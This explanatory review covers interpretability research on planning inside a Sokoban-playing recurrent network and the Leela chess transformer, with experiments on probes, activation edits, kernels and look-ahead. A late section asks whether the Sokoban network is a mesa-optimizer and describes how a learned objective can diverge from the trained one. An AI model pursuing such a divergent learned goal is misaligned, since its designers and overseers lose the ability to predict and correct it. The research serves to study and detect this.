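The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the weights for "never" at the squares on the short route and the weights for a single direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size instead.

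| Edited layer | Long path for the agent: probe weights | Random weights | Long route for the box: probe weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights did better than one might expect, and their results varied widely from one set to another, so part of the effect may come from merely disturbing the short route. The gap is still large in most cases. In the examples the researchers show, they added a direction arrow only at the start of the long route, and the network filled in the arrows along the rest of it.

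These were custom levels with one obvious alternative, and the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test, with about 24,000 edits on the most difficult standard levels. They used the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's reading for a chosen direction to at least α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

where p is the probe's list of weights for that direction. Editing a box arrow sent the box in the new direction 49.3 percent of the time. Many of the failures were cases in which the new direction would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 percent.

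Edits to the agent's own arrows worked only 7.1 percent of the time, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' custom levels. The design of those levels probably explains the difference. They gave the agent a free choice between two paths to the same boxes, whereas in ordinary play the agent's path depends largely on which box it has to push next, and from which side. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise conclude that the network gives the box arrows priority and uses the agent arrows as secondary guidance.

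Of the three conditions for planning, the best supported is that the plan influences what the agent does. The two studies edited separately trained networks by different methods, although they are not fully independent because the teams share a member and used similar probes. The influence is also limited, since the network usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing.

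### Pacing to gain time

At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a small loop and returns to where it began without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network learned this "pacing" because the extra steps give it time to compute a better plan.

Several results support them. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, before any irreversible push. The plan is also less developed when a loop begins. On hard levels, the box arrows had an F1 of 0.51 at that point, compared with 0.68 at the same point in levels without a loop. The score rose by about 0.0096 per step during a loop, compared with 0.0060 outside loops.

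The researchers also tested whether pauses could replace the loops. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. When they made the agent stand still for exactly as long as a loop would have lasted, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new networks that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often these agents waited instead of walking in loops.

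The extra time mostly prevents greedy mistakes. In levels that the network solves only with thinking steps, removing those steps makes it put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

Pacing could be a simple learned response to a half-finished plan, a heuristic that helps the network plan, rather than a decision based on a prediction that the plan will improve. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 of only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering "yes", and the researchers conclude that the network probably doesn't represent this information.

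The ability to use extra time appears during training along with the plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better a probe could read the two concepts from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved with five thinking steps. However, this is a correlation between two things that both improve with training, and a probe can't predict what an agent will do while it still moves erratically. In a more specific comparison, the copies whose arrows improved most during the thinking steps also tended to gain the most levels.

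### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Planning also requires the network to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, and the evidence is weakest for this requirement. The network appears to evaluate the corridor route before abandoning it, but a learned rule that erases arrows near certain arrangements of walls and boxes might produce the same result.

Bush and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but makes the level unsolvable. The network needed more thinking steps when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without any thinking steps, but needed three to solve at least half of those with the longest.

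We would expect this from a search that works backward from the far end and finds that the entrance has to stay open. In the examples shown, the agent's planned path grows back toward the entrance, and the greedy push disappears when the path gets there. But any process that passes information from square to square would also take longer in a longer corridor.

An experiment on 200 similar levels comes closer to a causal test. The network solved none of them without thinking steps. The researchers added one arrow at the corridor entrance, meaning "the agent will step here". This edit was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve levels that it would otherwise have failed. Directly editing the box's arrow in the same layer worked no better than adding random weights. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for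 conflicts in or just after the second layer. The result shows that the planned path affects what the network does with the box. But the network could be following a local rule such as "don't push a box onto a square you need to cross", which takes account of one consequence without predicting the whole plan's outcome.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a comparison of whole plans in the network and did not find one. A probe can read the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly from a whole layer, but the researchers suspect that the probe mostly counts the squares the agent will cross. They found no separate values for competing plans and no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once. The thinking time a level required also did not correspond to the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. The researchers conclude, with low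 confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. It may instead keep one plan and repair it with heuristics.

One failure that fits that description occurs in a level that Taufeeque and colleagues found. The agent pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off to make room for a second box, and then keeps swapping the two. Such cases are rare, and the network usually resolves conflicts between boxes. A system that compared the outcomes of complete plans should not get caught in this loop.

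The network thus revises its plans, and its revisions usually account for what a push would block. Whether this counts as evaluating plans depends on the definition. If detecting a conflict and repairing the route is enough, Bush and colleagues' examples and edits make a reasonable case that the network does it. Nobody has yet shown that the network compares the predicted results of alternatives, which a stricter definition would require.

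### A network shaped like its puzzle

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because the board is small, a push affects only neighboring squares, and the network's memory has one position for every square. This layout also seems to matter for performance. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved only 74 percent of levels, and they saw no comparable gain from giving such a network thinking steps.

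Because of the layout, researchers also knew where to look. A probe for one square needed only the activations at that square, and arrows drawn on a board are easy to check by eye. Bush and colleagues note that many other networks are unlikely to store concepts so neatly, and a probe would then need the activations from a whole layer.

Bush and colleagues also found similar plans in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, a DRC with nine layers and one tick, and a residual network, which has no memory between moves and has to rebuild its plan each time. All of these networks process the board as a grid. Outside Sokoban, the team has preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man, which is also a grid game. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behavior in model-free agents that search for food and avoid predators in large open arenas, which suggests that the ability may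 not depend on such a close match between the structure of the network and that of the task.

The DRC can solve some boards larger than those it was trained on, so its method isn't a memorized set of small boards, but its reach is limited. The last part of the network accepts only one board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the grid-shaped layers. With those layers left as they were, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. On a series of zigzag levels, it succeeded up to a size of 15×15 and failed on every larger one, however much thinking time it had.

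Probes and edits show what the network stores and whether it affects behavior, but not how one arrow leads to the next or what erases a route that fails. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) investigates both questions by examining the network's individual channels and the weights that connect them.

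## How the Sokoban network builds and corrects a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the weights of the network in their 2024 study that it extends routes from boxes and targets at the same time and cuts back those that run into obstacles. Where several directions remain possible, they suppress one another until only one is left. The research also appears as *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025).

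### Path channels

The network has three layers of 32 channels, so its memory consists of 96 grids of activations. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and tried to label it. In 20 of them, a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will later move in a particular direction. Ten channels do the same for the agent, and another 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the targets, eight encode the agent's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

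The earlier probes blended these channels together and so missed that some cover roughly the next ten moves while others cover moves about ten to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push in advance, and its direction appears in a short-term channel only after the first box has crossed. The network therefore stores some of the order of its moves, which the map of arrows did not show.

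Labels chosen by eye can be wrong, so the team checked how well they predict the activations. A regression using the visible objects on the board and the later moves of the agent and boxes predicted the box channels' activations with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 using the visible objects alone. The labels therefore capture much of what these channels represent, but far from all of it.

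The researchers then tested whether the network relies on the path channels to carry a plan from one move to the next. They replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would compute from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. This preserves quick calculations but removes anything the channels had stored for longer.

| Channels without their stored information | Drop in the solve rate |
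|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because interfering with more channels would probably do more damage whatever they contained. Losing the path channels' memory still did about four times as much harm. The other channels also matter somewhat, and the team thinks the network uses some of the unlabeled ones as heuristics on difficult levels.

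In another test, the researchers edited the activations at 10,000 moves and counted a success if they could get the agent to take any alternative action. The table compares these edits with edits based on the 2024 probes.

| What the edit changes | Path channels | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The channels' advantage over the probes is large for the agent but small for boxes, where the margins of error (about two percentage points either way) overlap. The agent channels still score much lower than the box channels, partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and the agent channels affect the next move only when it isn't.

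The connections between the channels help explain why boxes have priority. One channel for the agent's downward moves copies a channel for downward pushes, shifted up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent channels then compute a path to that position. Other channels select the move at the agent's current square and copy it to every square of the grid, where the last part of the network uses it. Edits to these final channels succeed about 99 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because the channels hold the move already chosen.

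### How a route grows

Each update of the network's memory applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board. The first kernels start the routes. They activate squares ahead of a box in a channel's direction when they detect one, and squares that lead up to a target when they detect one. These weights show how the arrows that Bush and colleagues had seen begin to grow from both ends.

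Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, lengthen the routes. In a channel for pushes to the right, one kernel extends a route forward from a box by passing activation to the next square on the right. Another extends a route backward from a target by passing activation to the left. Turn kernels pass activation between the channels for different directions, which lets a route go around corners. These kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls, targets and other boxes stop a route by adding negative values that cancel the activation spreading onto the wrong squares.

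Each kernel moves information only one square, but information spreads faster because the network applies nine layers in sequence before every move, and several layers have channels for the same direction. On a 20×20 level, routes reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as a transition model, the part of a planning algorithm that specifies which situation an action leads to. This is accurate in a narrow sense, because the weights capture that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right and that it can't enter a wall. But no kernel works out what the whole board would look like after the push. A standard search program tracks every box in each position it considers, whereas this network extends each box's route separately. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes blocking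 each other, and the team has explained less of how the network deals with that. For example, they can't yet say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

### A dead end, tick by tick

A small example shows how growth, pruning and competition can correct a plan. It uses invented numbers and much simpler rules than the network's own. In this grid, a box has to reach the target:

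```
box   a      b      wall
c     wall   wall   wall
d     e      f      target
```

The box could start to the right, through a and b, or down, through c, d, e and f. Only the lower route reaches the target. The example leaves out the agent and follows these rules:

- At the start, the box's square has 0.6 for "right" and 0.5 for "down". Square f has 0.5 for "right", because a push to the right from there puts the box on the target.
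- On each tick, every open end of a route grows by one square. The new square gets its neighbor's value minus 0.1, or minus 0.2 if the route turns. A square that the route reaches from both sides gets the sum.
- A square where the route can't continue gets −0.8.
- On the next tick, the square before it adds that negative value to its own. If the result is negative too, it passes back in the same way.
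- Once the correction has reached the box, the box's two directions compete, and each subtracts the other's value.

| Tick | Box, right | a, right | b | Box, down | c, down | d, right | e, right | f, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | – | – | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
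| 4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two halves of the lower route meet at d on tick 2. The upper route hits the wall on the same tick, but "right" is still the stronger direction at the box because the negative value takes two more ticks to reach it. On tick 4, "right" falls to 0.3 and "down" overtakes it. The competition on tick 5 leaves "down" as the only positive direction.

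The real network runs three ticks before each move. At that pace, an agent following these rules would push the box into the dead end if it moved immediately, but would push it down if it first waited for one move. Thinking steps could prevent greedy mistakes in the same way. In the real network, growth, pruning and competition happen simultaneously, and positive values also travel along a route and strengthen it.

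### Testing the pruning and the competition

The network prunes routes with the same kernels that extend them. A kernel that carries positive activation back from a target also carries negative activation back from a dead end. The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, show a level where negative values travel back from a wall along a route with several bends. When the researchers removed those values, the agent ignored the wall.

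The team also tested pruning on a larger set of cases by making negative activations positive and checking whether the neighboring square on the route still lost strength. The change prevented the loss 85.1 percent of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent of the time in the short-term channels. The team attributes the lower figure to other functions of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions, which the test did not separate from pruning. The evidence for pruning is therefore good for distant parts of a plan but less clear for the next few moves.

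The competition takes place among the short-term channels. In simplified form, the new activation for direction d at a square is

a′_d = σ(s · a_d + x · Σ a_k),

where the sum covers the other directions k and σ is the logistic function. The weight s is positive, so a direction strengthens itself, while x is negative, so it weakens its rivals. A small lead grows until one direction has suppressed the rest. Leaving the long-term channels out of this contest lets the network keep a later push through the same square.

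To test this "winner-takes-all" mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, one going down first and the other right first. Both routes were active at first, and then the network settled on "down" because its weight is slightly larger than the weight for "right". When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the connections select a route, but it comes from a single custom level.

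The team also traced the weights through training, using the measure

W = (s − x) / (|s| + |x|).

W jumped from −1 to +1 after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The jump exaggerates the underlying change, because W equals +1 whenever s is positive and x is negative, however small they are. The weights kept growing long afterwards. Still, the pattern appeared in the first 1 percent of training, within the period when Bush and colleagues saw plans emerge in their own network.

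A mechanism found in one trained network could be an accident of its random starting weights, so the team trained four more. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in each, including some long-term channels. All four had similar extension kernels. The team reports the winner-takes-all pattern in "most networks", so it may be less universal. The automatic method is imperfect, with an F1 of about 0.74 against the researchers' own labels for box and agent channels in the original network. The replication shows that similar structures keep appearing, but it compares channels and weights and doesn't repeat the causal tests.

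### Repairing a failure on large boards

The analysis also explained why the network fails on some boards much larger than those it trained on. As a route gets longer, the activations representing it fade, and on one 40×40 level the network couldn't extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had never required it to plan routes much longer than that.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to fix this by steering the weights instead of the activations. They multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. The network then solved that level at 40×40, although it had failed at 30×30 before. On the zigzag levels, the largest size it could solve rose from 15×15 to 25×25.

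Multiplying the weights by a larger factor, 1.4, did not work better. The plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. Larger weights help routes spread farther, but they apparently also make the network worse at abandoning bad routes.

The repair supports the team's diagnosis that the network fails on large levels because its activations fade. It is weaker evidence for the detailed account of path channels, because scaling only their kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that update the memory. Something outside the path channels seems to help maintain a long plan.

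### Why shorter routes usually win

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path channel's activation serves a similar purpose. The activation strengthens or weakens depending on what happens farther along the route, and the network chooses the direction with the higher value. In their slides, they more cautiously call it "sort of a value function".

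The path values differ from the reward in at least one way. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so a shorter solution earned more. The network does usually choose short routes, but the researchers found that path values don't represent length at all. Shorter routes win because their two ends meet sooner. If each end grows by v squares per tick, a gap of g squares closes after roughly

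t = g / (2v)

ticks. At the beginning the gap is almost the whole route, so the shortest route normally connects first. Its activation then strengthens and suppresses the alternatives.

To separate a route's length from how quickly the network completes it, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other seven, but each lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher activation because the straight-line kernels carried it there. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter route lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. The test used only one level and an artificial starting state, but the result is hard to explain if the network compares total lengths.

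A search can find short routes without comparing their lengths. Breadth-first search, for example, explores outward one step at a time, so the first route it completes is also a shortest one. The Sokoban network similarly favors short routes because of how its kernels spread activation. Its other preferences come from the particular weights it learned, which favor straight lines over turns and, in a tie, "down" over "right". The network also tends to extend routes toward boxes and targets that are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, instead of exploring every direction. Some choices remain unexplained. For instance, moving the agent by one square can change the network's plan even when the difference wouldn't matter to an optimal player.

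The 2024 study found no separate values for competing plans. The later work filled part of this gap in the evidence by finding values attached to competing directions. An obstacle several pushes away can change the first push, through weights that encode how boxes move. The network therefore evaluates a plan by its consequences in a limited way, mainly by testing whether a route can be completed. It has no known way to compare how good the results of two complete plans would be.

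### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say they have found a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

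The concept matters for safety because the mesa-objective may differ from the objective the designers trained for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the difference would show only when it met a blue door.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that researchers can hardly estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer if they don't know what an optimizer looks like. The Sokoban network's skill and its use of thinking time therefore can't show whether it is an optimizer, but an analysis of its weights might.

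The case for calling the network a mesa-optimizer is fairly strong. It builds candidate routes, extends them by rules that reflect how boxes move, and selects among them by a learned value. That value also differs from the reward, as the theory allows. In ordinary levels, the route that connects first is usually also the shorter one, much as the red object is also the door in the imagined mazes. In the rigged starting state, the two routes differed. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference between the value and the reward benign. They contrast their network with an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input, which they regard as "hardly agentic".

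It is less certain whether the network searches in the required sense. The team's slides define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The Sokoban network grows fragments of plans, and its directions compete square by square. But the 2019 definition doesn't require a system to complete every candidate plan before choosing, and many standard search programs also discard partial plans.

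The network less clearly meets the requirement of an explicit objective. Its path values are explicit in that researchers can read and edit them, but they measure how strongly a route has developed, and the team has found no component that scores arbitrary outcomes. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be spread across the kernels that start routes at targets, extend them and stop them at obstacles. Moving a target would change where the network tries to push boxes, but making it pursue a different kind of outcome, such as keeping boxes away from targets, would probably require changing many of the weights in those kernels.

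A network can be called a learned optimizer even if its range of goals is narrow. The blog post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a related maze network from the work that began this line of research at FAR AI, the organization behind the Sokoban analysis. The network learned from 9×9 mazes with marked solutions, and the post follows its output over 40 rounds on a 33×33 maze. The network appears to solve the maze by filling in dead ends, as negative values spread from them and positive values spread from the two ends of the path. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

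The Sokoban network does more than that, since its levels offer several routes and some pushes are irreversible, but the same objection applies to a lesser degree. Connecting boxes to targets is one fixed task, and the network's kernels can find new routes but not new kinds of means. It would probably fail the lever test from the key-and-door example, because nothing in its known mechanism would connect pulling a lever with getting a box to a target.

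The classic argument about power-seeking assumes a more general ability to recognize what would help achieve a goal, and the Sokoban network gives little reason to expect that training will produce that ability.

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 work, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it is hard to judge whether a given model is one. They also say it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective, or whether search is enough to give it one. "A narrow mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable description of the Sokoban network if a score spread over many squares counts as an explicit objective. Readers who require a separate objective that the system could apply to any plan will reject that description, even if they accept all the experiments.

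Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. They caution that other kinds of network, such as transformers, may learn a different algorithm.

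## Look-ahead in a chess network and the preferences that override it

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine in which a transformer guides a search program. The transformer also plays well without the search, so researchers can look for planning inside a strong network that was not built for research. The transformer has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. In a single pass, its policy head, the output used to choose moves, gives every legal move a probability. A bot that used only a similar network's policy reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

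The network treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token with its own activations. Components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes a 64×64 table of weights, called attention entries, which set how much information each square takes in from every other. In its last step, the network computes a move's probability from the activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, called the target square. Researchers can therefore guess where to look for information about a move, as with the Sokoban network. A second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

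### Search results absorbed into the weights

In normal play, the engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe its rule. At each position, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c sets how much the search explores.

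For example, suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits, including 90 to a quiet move with P = 0.6 and Q = −0.1 and one to a sacrifice with P = 0.05 and Q = 0.9. The quiet move scores about 0.03 and the sacrifice 1.4, so the search visits the sacrifice next, even though the policy head gave it a low probability. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

The policy head learns from the same visit counts. For each position, training reduces

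loss = −Σ π(a) · ln P(a),

where π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied learned from searches that an earlier network had guided.

A network trained this way produces in a single pass an answer that the search had to examine hundreds of positions to find. It might learn that certain arrangements of pieces usually lead the search to a certain move, which would be a heuristic even though a planner produced the examples. Or it might learn to represent the moves that follow and use them to choose the first one, which would be a compressed form of the search. Training rewards only matching the search's visit counts, so either solution would satisfy it.

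A heuristic learned from search results isn't decision-time planning, because another system made the predictions earlier. But the boundary is blurry, because a learned pattern can refer to the future. A network could learn to give up a knight whenever this would open a line for a rook next to the enemy king. The rule involves a later rook move, but the network could apply it without working out what happens after that move.

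### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation for both sides. They removed puzzles that a much smaller chess network could solve, puzzles that Leela could not solve, and puzzles where the opponent's reply was not fairly predictable, which left about 22,500. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second turn. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

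For activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that made Leela much less likely to play the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. Patching between the two boards therefore targets the information that Leela uses and the smaller network misses.

The researchers patched one square at a time in each layer. In the early layers, the changed square mattered most, and in the last layers the first move's target square did. In between, the target square of the third move became unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55.

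The log odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A move with a 50 percent probability has log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 gives a probability of about 13 percent, while subtracting 0.55 gives about 37 percent. The size of the drop also depends on the starting probability. Subtracting 1.88 from the log odds of a move with a 90 percent probability lowers that probability to about 58 percent.

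Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. In L12H12, an attention head in layer 12, the first move's target square often takes in information from the third move's target square. Setting that single attention entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The result is striking for one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, though the effect is this large only in a minority of puzzles.

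Another experiment comes closer to showing that Leela evaluates consequences. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece making that move and blocked the information those heads carry from its target square. If the piece was a rook, for instance, the network could no longer use the rook heads to work out what the rook would attack from its new square. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

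The researchers also trained a probe to predict the target square of the third move from that of the first. It was 92 percent accurate after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized network.

These experiments are strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in the positions the researchers selected. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line when it fails. The results therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, or whether and how it does so when it makes a mistake.

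Oddly, the second move also seems to matter little, even though a player who looks ahead has to consider the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the reply's target square. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece, so patching can't separate the two moves. But the reply's square was not especially important in the other puzzles either. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since they selected puzzles with predictable replies. Alternatively, erasing the opponent's best reply may have little effect because it doesn't make the first move any worse.

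Most of the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the special entry in L12H12 mattered less than zeroing all the other entries, so the head may specialize in sacrifices that the opponent captures.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to later moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one, while in a "123" puzzle all three land on different squares. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate, but no single head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles.

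Patching the fifth move's square affected Leela's choice in most groups of longer puzzles. The effect was strong in the 11223 group but barely visible in the 11233 group. For the seventh move, the patching effects were small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Leela's look-ahead therefore appears to reach about seven moves at most, and not reliably.

L12H12 responds to similar patterns at different points in a line. If the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth lands on a different one, the head tends to carry information from the fifth move, much as it does from the third move in a 112 puzzle. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela reuses a general mechanism instead of learning a separate rule for each distance. The pattern has exceptions, and it holds only partly for the seventh move.

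Cruz's probes also predicted the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves in the sequence, with high accuracy, even though patching those squares had no clear direct effect. Leela evidently represents the replies, but nobody has shown how it uses them.

Planning also involves comparing possible actions, but Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play. To study alternatives, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each and both led to a clear continuation. Only about 600 puzzles met these and several other conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, which suggests that Leela carries information about the later moves of both lines.

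This is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two outcomes. Its move probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so weakening one candidate raises the others. Leela could evaluate each move separately and compare the results only at the output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a newer Leela network's computations into interpretable features. They found that it processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways, which is consistent with separate evaluation.

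Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Among other ideas for future work, Cruz suggests trying versions of chess with slightly different rules. This would resemble replacing the key with a lever in the grid example, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Leela's knowledge of how pieces move is fixed in its weights, so even a network that plans could keep planning by the old rules.

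### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

Sandmann and colleagues investigated what happens to the look-ahead when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. They mainly used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. A logit is a network's raw score for an option, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The logit lens passes the activations from an intermediate layer straight to the output head. For Leela, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and read a full set of move probabilities from the policy head.

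These readings could be meaningless, because the policy head was trained only on the final layer's output. To check, the researchers used each layer's reading to choose moves and ran games between the resulting policies. Their Elo ratings, a standard measure of chess strength, rose from 351 at the input to roughly 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at the final output. The readings are therefore usable chess policies, though the early ones are weak.

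The researchers then looked for "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues for difficulty and predictable replies. They also required Leela to find each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filters and Leela solved.

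In one of them, the queen can capture a piece on f1 and force checkmate on the player's next turn. The table shows the probability of this move at several points in the network, and of the quiet queen move that Leela ranks above it at the end.

| Reading | Queen takes on f1 | Queen moves to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | less than 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | less than 0.1% |
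| Layer 10 | 59.3% | less than 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The correct move already has the highest probability at layer 0, long before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. But the queen's four possible captures share 98 percent of the probability at that layer, so the move's high ranking probably reflects a simple preference for captures. A correct answer in a middle layer therefore doesn't prove that Leela found it by looking ahead.

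Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same shift in importance from the third move's square to the first move's, and zeroing the special entry in L12H12 again had an unusually large effect. In the example, zeroing that entry reduced the right move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

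The researchers also estimated how often look-ahead is present and how often the right answer depends on it. They counted it as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9 percent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. In 2,068 of these, the right move also ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the one entry in L12H12 displaced it from first place in 29.9 percent of those cases, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other entries. Cutting a similar entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 percent.

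These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. They support the claim that look-ahead usually operates in forgotten puzzles and often produces the right answer, but they don't show that it always does. Some of the forgotten answers may come from heuristics that happen to favor captures and checks.

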